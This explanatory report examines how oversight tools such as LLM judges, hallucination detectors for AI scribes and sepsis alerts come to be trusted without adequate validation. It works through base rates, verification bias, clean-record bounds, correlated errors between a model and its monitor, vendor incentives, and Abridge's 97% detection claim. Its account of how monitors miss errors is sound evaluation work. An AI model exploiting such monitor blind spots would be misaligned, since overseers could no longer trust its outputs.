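# How unvalidated AI oversight tools come to be relied on

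## What oversight tools do and what it means to validate one

An oversight tool is software that looks for signs that something has gone wrong with an AI system, a patient or another person. It usually produces a flag, score or alarm for staff to act on. Hospitals, universities and AI developers use such tools. To rely on one sensibly, they need evidence that it finds the errors it should in cases like theirs, without overwhelming staff with false alarms.

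A hospital may use an AI scribe, which drafts the medical note from a recording of the consultation. A detector of unsupported claims compares each statement in the draft with the transcript and flags those the transcript does not support (popularly called hallucinations). On its wards, the same hospital may use a sepsis alert, which scans patients' records and warns staff that someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A university may run a detector of AI-written text, which scores a student's essay on how likely it is that a chatbot wrote it.

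The first of these tools is a monitor, which watches the outputs or behaviour of an AI system. A monitor that can also block or change an output is called a guardrail. Many monitors are themselves large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. An LLM that grades or checks an AI system's output is called an LLM judge.

### AI that watches AI and AI that watches people

Sepsis alerts and essay detectors monitor people, not AI systems. Researchers have studied patient alerts for much longer than AI monitors, and some of what they have learned applies to both. When the event is rare, whether it is sepsis or a false sentence, false alarms can outnumber true ones, and staff can grow used to any alarm.

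The reasons a sepsis model fails carry over less well to an LLM judge. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train a sepsis model for one task on data from a bounded population, so its performance will decay as patients and outcomes change. Developers don't train a general-purpose LLM for any one clinical task or population, and its performance varies with the prompt, the setting and the age of its knowledge. A hospital that has learned from its sepsis alert to watch for shifts in the patient population would be watching for only some of the reasons an LLM judge can fail.

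In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), of the device centre at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argue that a model meant to monitor another model after release must first be shown to replicate human assessment, because its own errors affect its judgments. They also note that an evaluator may prefer text that the same model produced, a bias with no obvious counterpart in a sepsis alert.

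Any error rate for AI-written text, and any catch rate for a tool that checks it, depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and had AI reviewers check the candidate errors in the notes. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, they changed only the reviewing instruction, keeping the model, the evidence and all settings the same. The reviewers confirmed 9.3% of the candidates as errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

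Medical device regulators faced a similar problem long ago. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) asks makers to compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. Where no such standard exists, the FDA recommends that makers report only agreement with another method. As the FDA explains, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." The same caution applies to an LLM judge when the only supporting evidence is its agreement with another LLM.

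### Reading an accuracy figure

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 AI outputs, of which 100 contain an error. The base rate, or the share of all outputs that contain an error, is 1%. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the outputs with errors, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the error-free outputs unflagged.

| | Contains an error | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
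| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 95 errors, misses 5 and raises 495 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 95 out of 590, or about 16%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

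At a base rate of 1%, harmless outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool gets right, is misleading here. The monitor is right on 9,500 outputs, or 95%. A tool that never raised an alarm would catch nothing, yet it would be right on 9,900 outputs, or 99%.

A monitor with a positive predictive value of 16% can still be useful. Someone who reads only the 590 flagged outputs will see 95 of the 100 errors, with about five false alarms for each. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ovarian tumours, where doctors often recommend more extensive surgery once the estimated risk of cancer reaches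 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. For a monitor that flags spelling mistakes, even five false alarms per error might be too many.

High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a tool works, since a tool that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Some published tests still measure only sensitivity. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that AI reviewing systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, but did not measure false positives. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers and included the clean copies needed to count false alarms. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, report both missed errors and false alarms for their own checker of AI papers.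 It caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and the researchers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 flags they reviewed on published papers. The two figures come from different sets of papers, and the people who confirmed the flags had built the tool, but readers can at least see how much the checker misses and how often its flags are right.

Many tools produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. The usual summary of such a tool's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen one of the 100 bad outputs a higher score than a randomly chosen one of the 9,900 harmless ones. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it does not depend on the alarm threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note that someone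 could divide every risk estimate by 100, so that no patient ever reached the threshold for surgery, and the AUROC would stay the same. They defend the measure against critics who think it misleading for rare events, but they hold that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful.

### Four meanings of "unvalidated"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes its definition of validation from an international standard. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines validating a system as confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". For an oversight tool, that means evidence that it does its stated job on the kinds of cases it will be used on. A tool can have that evidence for one hospital and lack it for another. People often read more into the word than this. *Evaluation of clinical prediction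 models (part 1)* calls it "ill defined" and warns that readers may wrongly take a "validated" model as approved for clinical use. "Unvalidated" is equally loose and covers four different conditions.

The maker of an oversight tool may never have tested it. Outsiders can seldom tell an untested tool from one whose maker kept the test results private, and in either case a buyer has no results to judge the tool by.

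More often, the maker has tested the tool itself. For example, Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper on a detector of unsupported claims, relies on the company's internal benchmarks. Such a test may be careful, but the maker chose the cases, set the standard for an error and decided what to publish. Fox and colleagues reviewed several scribe vendors' evaluations of their own products and found that none published the full instrument behind its numbers, which others would need to repeat the count.

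Other tools have passed a test, but in a different setting from the one where they are used. Internal validation tests a tool on the population that supplied its development data, while external validation tests it on data from a place or time not used to build it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how performance can drop when the test data change. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 at external validation. More uniform patient groups explained about a third of the drop. A model that detected hip fractures from X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on its own test set, but 0.52, hardly better than guessing, when researchers compared patients matched on their characteristics and on details such as the make of the scanner.

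Even if a tool ranks cases equally well everywhere, its alarms can be correct more often in some places than in others. In one study the paper cites, 26% of patients with an ovarian tumour at specialist cancer centres had a malignant one, against 10% at other hospitals. A test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity at both would be right in about 87% of its alarms at the cancer centres and 68% at the others. Accuracy can also change over time. A model that predicts deaths after heart surgery forecast a death rate of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the forecast was 7.6% and the actual rate 2.8%. The paper concludes that one external study is "only a snapshot" and recommends validating a model locally, on the institution's own cases, before using it there.

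Finally, a tool may stay in use despite doing badly in a test, as the Epic Sepsis Model did after an outside validation in 2021. More testing would not solve this problem, because the evidence already exists and the failure lies with whoever had reason to act on it and did not.

### What peer review does and does not establish

Evidence for an oversight tool often appears first in a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review. The health research preprint server medRxiv screens submissions for plagiarism, non-scientific content and material that could endanger health, and checks for ethical oversight and trial registration. This process typically takes two to four days. It does not certify the findings, and medRxiv warns readers that its papers may contain errors.

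Peer review adds a critical reading by outside experts, who look for weaknesses in the assumptions, methods and conclusions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations guide medical journals, states in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that peer review helps editors choose papers and often improves the reporting, but that its actual value is "widely debated". Some journals ask an independent statistician to analyse trial data before they accept a paper, while others only ask the authors whether outsiders can see the data.

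Peer reviewers also miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, received three papers with nine major errors planted in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Reviewers had also missed the errors counted by Bianchi and colleagues, whose checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers, though most were minor and roughly one flag in six was probably wrong.

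The larger limit is that referees, however carefully they read, judge only a manuscript describing a test on particular cases at a particular time. They will not have tried the tool on the records of the hospital that later buys it. A paper that passes review may also come from the tool's maker, as did one comparison that Fox and colleagues discuss. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues question the rule at some journals that every paper on a new model must include an external validation, since it may encourage authors to report one favourable result from one setting. A preprint that includes its cases and prompts may be more useful to a buyer than a refereed paper that doesn't, because a hospital can use them to repeat the test on its own products.

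### From claim to reliance

An accuracy figure usually passes through several stages before it reaches a hospital ward or classroom, and at each stage someone could ask for evidence.

Validation begins with an internal test, in which the maker runs the tool on cases it has collected or constructed. At this point only the maker's scientists and managers can see everything, unless medical device law covers the tool and a regulator can ask to see it all too. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on diagnostic tests suggests that a regulator might want the test compared with a reference standard, in the kind of patients it is meant for, with sensitivity, specificity and the uncertainty around both reported.

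The maker then writes up the result. If the write-up goes to a journal, editors and referees can question it. A company can publish a white paper without anyone's approval, so readers have to ask for the test cases and the standard that the reviewers applied. When the sales department turns the write-up into a claim on a web page or a slide, it can easily leave out the test set and the false-alarm rate. Prospective customers, journalists and consumer-protection authorities can ask for them.

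The buyer probably has the most leverage just before purchase, when the maker still wants the sale. A hospital's purchasing committee or a university's IT office can ask who ran the test, where, and how many false alarms there were. Fox and colleagues suggest that anyone shown an error rate ask "under what instrument?" The buyer can also make the contract conditional on a local validation.

Next, technical staff link the tool to the patient record or the essay-submission system, and someone sets the alarm threshold. This is the natural time for a silent trial (also known as shadow deployment), in which the tool runs on live cases with its output hidden from staff, and the institution compares the flags with what actually happened. The clinicians or teachers who will receive the alarms have good reason to insist on a silent trial.

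Reliance develops last, without anyone formally approving it. Staff who have seen the tool get things right start to skip checks they used to make and to treat the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking automation bias. Nurses, patients, accused students and courts can still ask for evidence at this stage, but by then the tool has already shaped decisions. The evidence may also describe a different version of the tool from the one in use. Fox and colleagues could obtain no version number for any of the three scribes they audited, and Kellogg and colleagues warn that institutions may not know when a vendor has updated its model. They add that clinicians who rely on LLMs can lose the skill to do the work unaided, which makes a system hard to switch off even when someone notices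 it getting worse.

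## Why a weak oversight tool can look reliable

An oversight tool may miss half the errors it checks for without its users noticing. They see the alarms it raises, some of which are correct. To judge the tool, they would also need to see the errors it missed, which ordinary work rarely reveals. Most of the reasons a weak tool can look reliable are statistical, but one is commercial, since a vendor may have little to gain from finding out how much its tool misses.

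### Misses that nobody records

The monitor checks 10,000 outputs, 100 of which contain an error. If its sensitivity falls from 95% to 50% while its specificity stays at 95%, staff receive 545 flags instead of 590, and 50 of them are correct instead of 95. The monitor misses the other 50 errors, which are among the 9,455 unflagged outputs that nobody reads.

Someone who kept count would notice that the share of correct flags had dropped from 16% to 9%, but could not tell why. A monitor that still had its old 95% sensitivity would produce almost the same log if the AI system had improved and now made 53 errors instead of 100. A hospital that calculated the monitor's sensitivity from the cases it had checked would find that the monitor had caught 50 errors out of 50.

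Statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes described it for medical tests in 1983. Patients with a positive result are more likely to go on to the definitive test. As *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains, leaving out the patients who don't have that test overstates the first test's sensitivity and understates its specificity. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links verification bias to what machine-learning researchers call selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the bias in 54% of them. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found that it was the most frequent source of bias in the thyroid diagnosis studies it reviewed,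 some of which were on AI, because laboratories generally had tissue only from the nodules that surgeons removed.

The remedy is to read some of the unflagged outputs, chosen at random. With 50 errors among 9,455 outputs, the chance that a check of 200 finds none of them is

(1 − 50/9,455)^200 ≈ 0.35

If a monitor misses half of all errors, a hospital that reads 200 unflagged outputs still has about a 35% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to read about 565. Finding one error would not prove that the monitor is weak, because the original monitor, with 95% sensitivity, leaves 5 errors among 9,410 unflagged outputs, and a check of 565 would find at least one of those about a quarter of the time.

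Estimating sensitivity also requires correcting for cases that were never checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Suppose 500 people are screened for cancer by imaging. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are representative of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

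That correction depends on five patients. If the biopsies had found two missed cancers, the corrected figure would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one missed cancer and 100% with none. In simulated studies of 5,000 people with 10% verified, the corrected AUROC ranged from about 0.58 to 0.86, when the true value was 0.75. Cronin and Vickers compare that precision to that of a fully verified study of only 100 people.

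Lawyers face the same problem when they search large collections of email by keyword. They check a random sample of the documents the search left behind, which they call elusion testing. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute in Illinois, one side read 2,397 leftover documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. That rate implied about 530 relevant documents among all 662,502 left behind. A single extra search term then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The court's special master wrote in 2023 that the low rate might be "misleading" and ordered a further review. The equivalent rate for the weakened monitor is also low, at 50 in 9,455, or 0.5%, even though the monitor misses half the errors.

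*PinSieve* (2026) describes a commercial content-screening system whose operators routinely audit some of the items it passes. Each item has a known chance of being audited, and the operators weight the results accordingly, so a miss found in an item with a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty misses. They can then audit doubtful items more often and still estimate the overall miss rate.

All of this matters less where misses are discovered anyway. If an alert fails to flag a patient's sepsis, the patient will usually get sicker, clinicians will make the diagnosis, and the hospital can later count the cases the alert missed. But an invented sentence about a normal knee examination could sit unnoticed in a medical record for years.

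### What a clean record can prove

Vendors sometimes go further and claim that serious errors almost never happen. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 for its clinical summaries. One can calculate how much checking such a claim requires.

Suppose the true rate of an event is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

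(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". To put the upper bound at 1 in 100,000, someone has to review about 300,000 cases and find no events. If they find one event, they need roughly 470,000 cases.

The rule is an old one in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when keyhole surgery was spreading and some were reporting no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%. Software engineers reached a similar conclusion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 showing that it takes very many trials to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

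A clean record can still be useful evidence, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to safety tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one well-known test set, is still consistent with a rate of nearly 0.6%. But if a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. Clean results provide hardly any evidence about rarer harms, since 520 clean prompts shift the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 0.77.

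Two of the rule's assumptions tend to fail in practice, and both failures make the vendor's tool look more reliable than the evidence supports. The first assumption is that the cases are independent. Three hundred thousand statements from one clinic's notes, written by the same model from the same template, contain less information than the same number drawn from many settings. The second is that reviewers notice every event they look at. If they notice only half, the bound doubles and the vendor needs 600,000 cases. If they do only as well as the BMJ referees in Schroter and colleagues' trial, who found fewer than three in ten planted errors in their first paper, the vendor needs about a million. And if staff read only flagged outputs, a year without reported events is very little evidence about the unflagged ones.

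Testers can estimate a monitor's sensitivity by planting errors instead of waiting for rare ones to occur naturally. A few hundred planted errors can give a usable estimate. But they don't show how often real errors happen, and they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

### Predicting what clinicians already know

A tool can also do well in a test because the answer is already in its data. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders go into the record that the sepsis alert scans. They may raise the patient's score hours before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher looking back will then see a high score followed by sepsis and count it as a successful prediction.

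In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to 40 of these patients before they meet the formal definition of sepsis, and to 38 of the other 950. A tool that raises an alarm whenever it finds an antibiotic order would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, even though doctors would learn nothing from it.

*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes two ways a weak tool can look reliable. Incorporation bias occurs when a model's inputs also help to define the outcome, as when antibiotics count towards both the risk score and the diagnosis. Diagnostic suspicion bias is subtler because it can occur even when the model doesn't use treatment data. Doctors order certain tests only once they are worried, so the presence of a test result is itself evidence of their suspicion. Once a tool is in use, its alarms can also prompt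 doctors to prescribe antibiotics, and if the definition of sepsis includes antibiotics, those prescriptions make the alarms more likely to be counted as correct.

The obvious safeguard is to count only the predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) did this for the Epic Sepsis Model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* and found that, on those predictions, it ranked patients no better than guessing. Tjandra, quoted in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, said that the model's strong performance with later data "does not align with what would aid clinicians in practice".

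Contamination isn't always large, though, so it has to be tested for. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the second version of the Epic model lost no more than 0.03 of its AUROC at any of four sites under a comparable check. The measured effect also depends on what counts as the first sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ignoring predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics did not change the AUROC under one common definition, but ignoring those made after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. A strict cut-off also removes the patients whose illness was easiest to recognise, which leaves a harder set of cases for the tool.

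Monitors of AI systems could have the same flaw. If a monitor of chatbot conversations reads the user's next message, it may "detect" an error that the user has just complained about.

### Monitors that share a model's mistakes

Another problem, specific to using AI to monitor AI, is that both systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI scribe makes an error in 1% of its outputs, and the maker of a monitor reports that the monitor misses 5% of errors, based on tests with errors that people planted. A buyer might multiply the two rates and expect 5 errors to get past both systems in 10,000 outputs. That estimate is valid only if the monitor catches the scribe's own errors as often as it caught the planted ones. If both systems run on similar models, whatever led the scribe to misread the conversation may lead the monitor to misread it too. At worst, the monitor misses all 100 of the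 scribe's errors, 20 times the number the buyer expected.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often LLM judges are wrong on the same questions. They gave three leading models from different companies 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. On a set of 300 safety questions, where all three models were less accurate, the figure was 72%, 2.5 times the rate expected from independent errors.

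If a 7.7-fold excess applied to the scribe and its monitor, about 39 of the 100 errors would get through instead of 5. With a 2.5-fold excess, about 12 would. These figures are only illustrations, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from checking a note against a recording.

Buying the monitor from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among models with the same developer or base architecture, but also among models that are individually more accurate. On their main test, Hossain and colleagues found that the average error correlation was nearly the same for pairs of leading models from different companies (0.42) as for pairs from one company (0.40). Changing the type of judge doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs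 with models built specifically for grading and found that the two kinds made errors in many of the same places.

Mixing leading models with smaller ones that anyone can download did reduce the overlap, and the correlation was only 0.07. But the smaller models were much less accurate. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

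Shared errors also make the random check unreliable if a second LLM does it to save money. Suppose a hospital has a second LLM read all 9,455 unflagged outputs, which contain 50 errors the monitor missed, and it overlooks 64% of those errors. It will find 18, and the hospital will conclude that the monitor caught 50 errors out of 68, a sensitivity of 74%, when the true sensitivity is 50%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same effect when a judge grades clinical text written by a model from its own family, because errors that neither model can recognise raise the score.

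Some of the overlap, but not all, arises because some cases are hard for everyone. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for the leading models, the average correlation on the main test fell from 0.47 to 0.28. A monitor that shares a scribe's blind spots can still be useful, because many of the scribe's errors may be one-off slips that a similar model, given the transcript and a narrower task, could well catch. To find out whether it does catch them, a buyer needs to test it on errors that this particular scribe made and that people found.

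### Why good tests may not pay

A vendor could run such tests and publish the results, but whether it has a reason to depends on the market. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an economics paper on used cars, is the usual starting point for this question. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The cars on offer therefore have an average quality of p/2, so a buyer would pay p for a car worth 0.75p to them on average. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

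Suppose a good tool for checking AI notes is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, a poor one is worth $20,000, and half of those on sale are good. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most $60,000. A vendor that spends $30,000 on an independent test still gets at most $60,000 if the hospital can't tell that test from a rival's white paper. If the good tool costs $70,000 a year to build and maintain, its maker will stop selling it, and only poor ones will remain.

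The analogy to Akerlof's used-car market is imperfect because car owners learn what their cars are like by driving them, whereas the vendor of an untested tool may know no more than the buyer does. In Akerlof's model, equal ignorance would not by itself make the market collapse. But a vendor can choose whether to test its tool, and if buyers don't pay more for good evidence, the vendor saves money by not testing.

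Markets have defences against this. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) notes that economists have long seen reputation as a way to make sellers keep their promises without going to court. A company that expects to sell to the same hospitals for years loses future sales if it sells them a bad tool. Vendors with good results also have a reason to publish them, and once some do, buyers can treat a vendor's failure to publish as a bad sign.

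Each of these defences depends on buyers eventually finding out about quality. A diner can tell at once that a hamburger is bad, but a hospital whose monitor misses half the errors may never find out, for the reasons already given, and will renew the contract. A guarantee of 95% sensitivity gives little protection if nobody counts the misses, or if the vendor changes the model a month after the test. Published results help the better vendor only if buyers can compare them. Fox and colleagues' experiment suggests how hard that can be, since changing the instruction moved the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%.

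The defences should work better where failures are visible and traceable, as with a sepsis alert whose misses turn up in later diagnoses, or where several hospitals pool the results of random checks. They also work better against false alarms than against missed errors, because staff notice and complain about every false alarm, while most missed errors go unnoticed. A vendor that responds to complaints therefore has a reason to raise the alarm threshold, which makes the tool more pleasant to use but causes it to miss more errors.

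## What stands behind published accuracy claims

Vendors publish some evidence, and several research teams have counted how much exists for medical AI products, but those counts mostly cover software that reads scans and other patient data. Learning about AI that monitors other AI requires tracing individual claims from the original test to the marketing. Claims by two companies can be traced in fair detail. Abridge sells a detector that checks the notes its own AI scribe writes, and Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that talk to patients by phone under the supervision of other models.

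### Evidence for authorised medical AI

By 5 December 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched the FDA's public summaries of these devices for links to registered clinical trials, then looked for the trials' results. It found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve of the 34 had results in the trial registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three had a trial that mainly measured an outcome for patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the rest measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 trials enrolled no more than 500 people.

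The true number of trials is probably higher. A summary written at clearance can't link to a trial that starts afterwards. The researchers also could not get the full text of every summary, and they did not look for unregistered studies. However, the abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective (following patients forward from the start of the study), while a table in the same paper lists four as retrospective.

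Reviews of the European market applied a less strict standard and found more evidence. For *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch team searched in 2020 for any peer-reviewed study of 100 radiology products with a CE mark, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the European Union. They found none for 64 of the products. An update with the same main title (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) covered 173 products on sale in March 2023 and found none for 34% of them. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 39% to 81%.

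Both reviews rank studies on a six-level scale that two researchers devised for medical imaging in 1991. Level 2 studies measure the product's accuracy on its own. Level 3 studies test whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the product than without it, and level 5 studies test whether patients do better. The share of products with any study at level 3 or above rose from 18% to 31% between the two reviews. The share of studies with no vendor funding or vendor co-authors fell from 49% to 45%, which could easily be chance.

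Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials for 0.3% of the radiology devices on the FDA's list, whereas Antonissen and colleagues found evidence for 66% of radiology products in Europe. The two lists differ, but most of the gap comes from what each team counted. A single retrospective accuracy study by the vendor is enough to put a product among the 66%. Anyone who hears that a product "has published evidence" should probably assume evidence of about that quality until they have seen the paper.

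Not every product needs a trial on patients. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough for software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, and that further studies might only raise the price. That argument is weaker for an oversight tool, because an alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it well, and a level 2 study does not test whether they do.

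European law requires makers to supply clinical evidence before they get a CE mark, but Antonissen and colleagues point out that this evidence is not public, so buyers cannot see it. American disclosure is patchy too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found a reported sample size for 47% of them and a randomised trial for six. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, describes a separate review of 903 devices, 56% of which had a clinical performance study available when they were cleared.

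None of these reviews counts oversight tools. The term would cover software that flags a suspected bleed on a brain scan so that a radiologist looks at it sooner, but not software that measures the volume of a brain region. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a count. It sorted 1,016 authorisations by what the AI does and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use, but that category doesn't separate oversight tools from the rest. Tools that check AI-written notes appear in these reviews only if a regulator has authorised them as medical devices.

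### Abridge's 97%

Abridge's guardrail consists of two systems that check and correct the AI scribe's draft note before the clinician reviews it. The first, a detector, is a language model that Abridge trained on more than 50,000 examples. It compares each claim in the draft with the transcript and the patient's record and gives a reason for its verdict. The second system corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient mentions taking Prozac and then remembers that the drug is Lexapro. The draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro.

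The August 2025 white paper reports a test on more than 10,000 "realistic clinical encounters". The test set contains realistic claims from clinical notes and altered versions that the encounter does not support. Abridge's detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, caught 82%. Abridge points out that GPT-4o missed six times as many, 18% against 3%.

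Abridge publishes its definitions. It grades each claim on a five-step scale from "directly supported" to "contradiction", and grades unsupported claims by how much harm they could do. It reports that board-certified physicians spent more than a thousand hours on annotation and validation. But the web version of the white paper omits the false alarm rate and the share of test claims that were unsupported.

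Suppose a batch of notes contains 10,000 claims, of which 200 are unsupported. A detector with 97% sensitivity catches 194 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 98 supported claims, and about two in three of its flags are correct. If its specificity is 90%, it flags 980 supported claims, and only about one in six of its flags is correct. Whenever the second system, which edits the notes, fails to dismiss a false alarm, it changes or deletes something true, and the clinician gets a note that still reads well.

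The comparison with GPT-4o has the same gap. A model that flags more claims will catch more of the bad ones, so the difference between 97% and 82% could partly reflect how readily each model flags claims. GPT-4o's result also depends on its instructions, which the web version does not give. Fox and colleagues' experiment showed that the instruction alone can change such results drastically, so the 15-point difference is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions.

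It is also unclear who decided which claims were unsupported. The physicians' thousand hours would average six minutes for each of the 10,000 encounters, and those hours also covered other work. Many of the labels may therefore come from how Abridge altered the claims, with no physician reading the whole conversation. That is a reasonable way to build a large test, but the test then measures how well the detector finds the kinds of alterations Abridge thought to make. The white paper does not say whether the physicians worked for Abridge, and it does not break the 97% down by severity. A detector could catch 97% of unsupported claims overall and still miss many of the subtle mistakes, such as a slightly wrong dose, that Abridge counts among the most dangerous.

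The detector checks what is in the note, so it cannot flag a symptom that the scribe left out. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that omissions were the most common errors in other studies of AI scribes. The detector also depends on the transcript. If the speech recognition software mishears a drug's name, the note and the transcript can agree and both be wrong. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, a 2024 Abridge white paper by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, reports that the company's speech recognition captured 97.0% of medical terms on one internal benchmark.

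The 2024 white paper does describe checks on live notes. Abridge runs blinded comparisons between old and new versions, releases upgrades first to a small group of trained clinicians, and tracks users' edits and star ratings, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for visits in English. These are sensible checks on the notes as a whole, but they do not measure how many unsupported claims get past the detector, because a clinician who overlooks an invented sentence will not edit it and may well give the note five stars.

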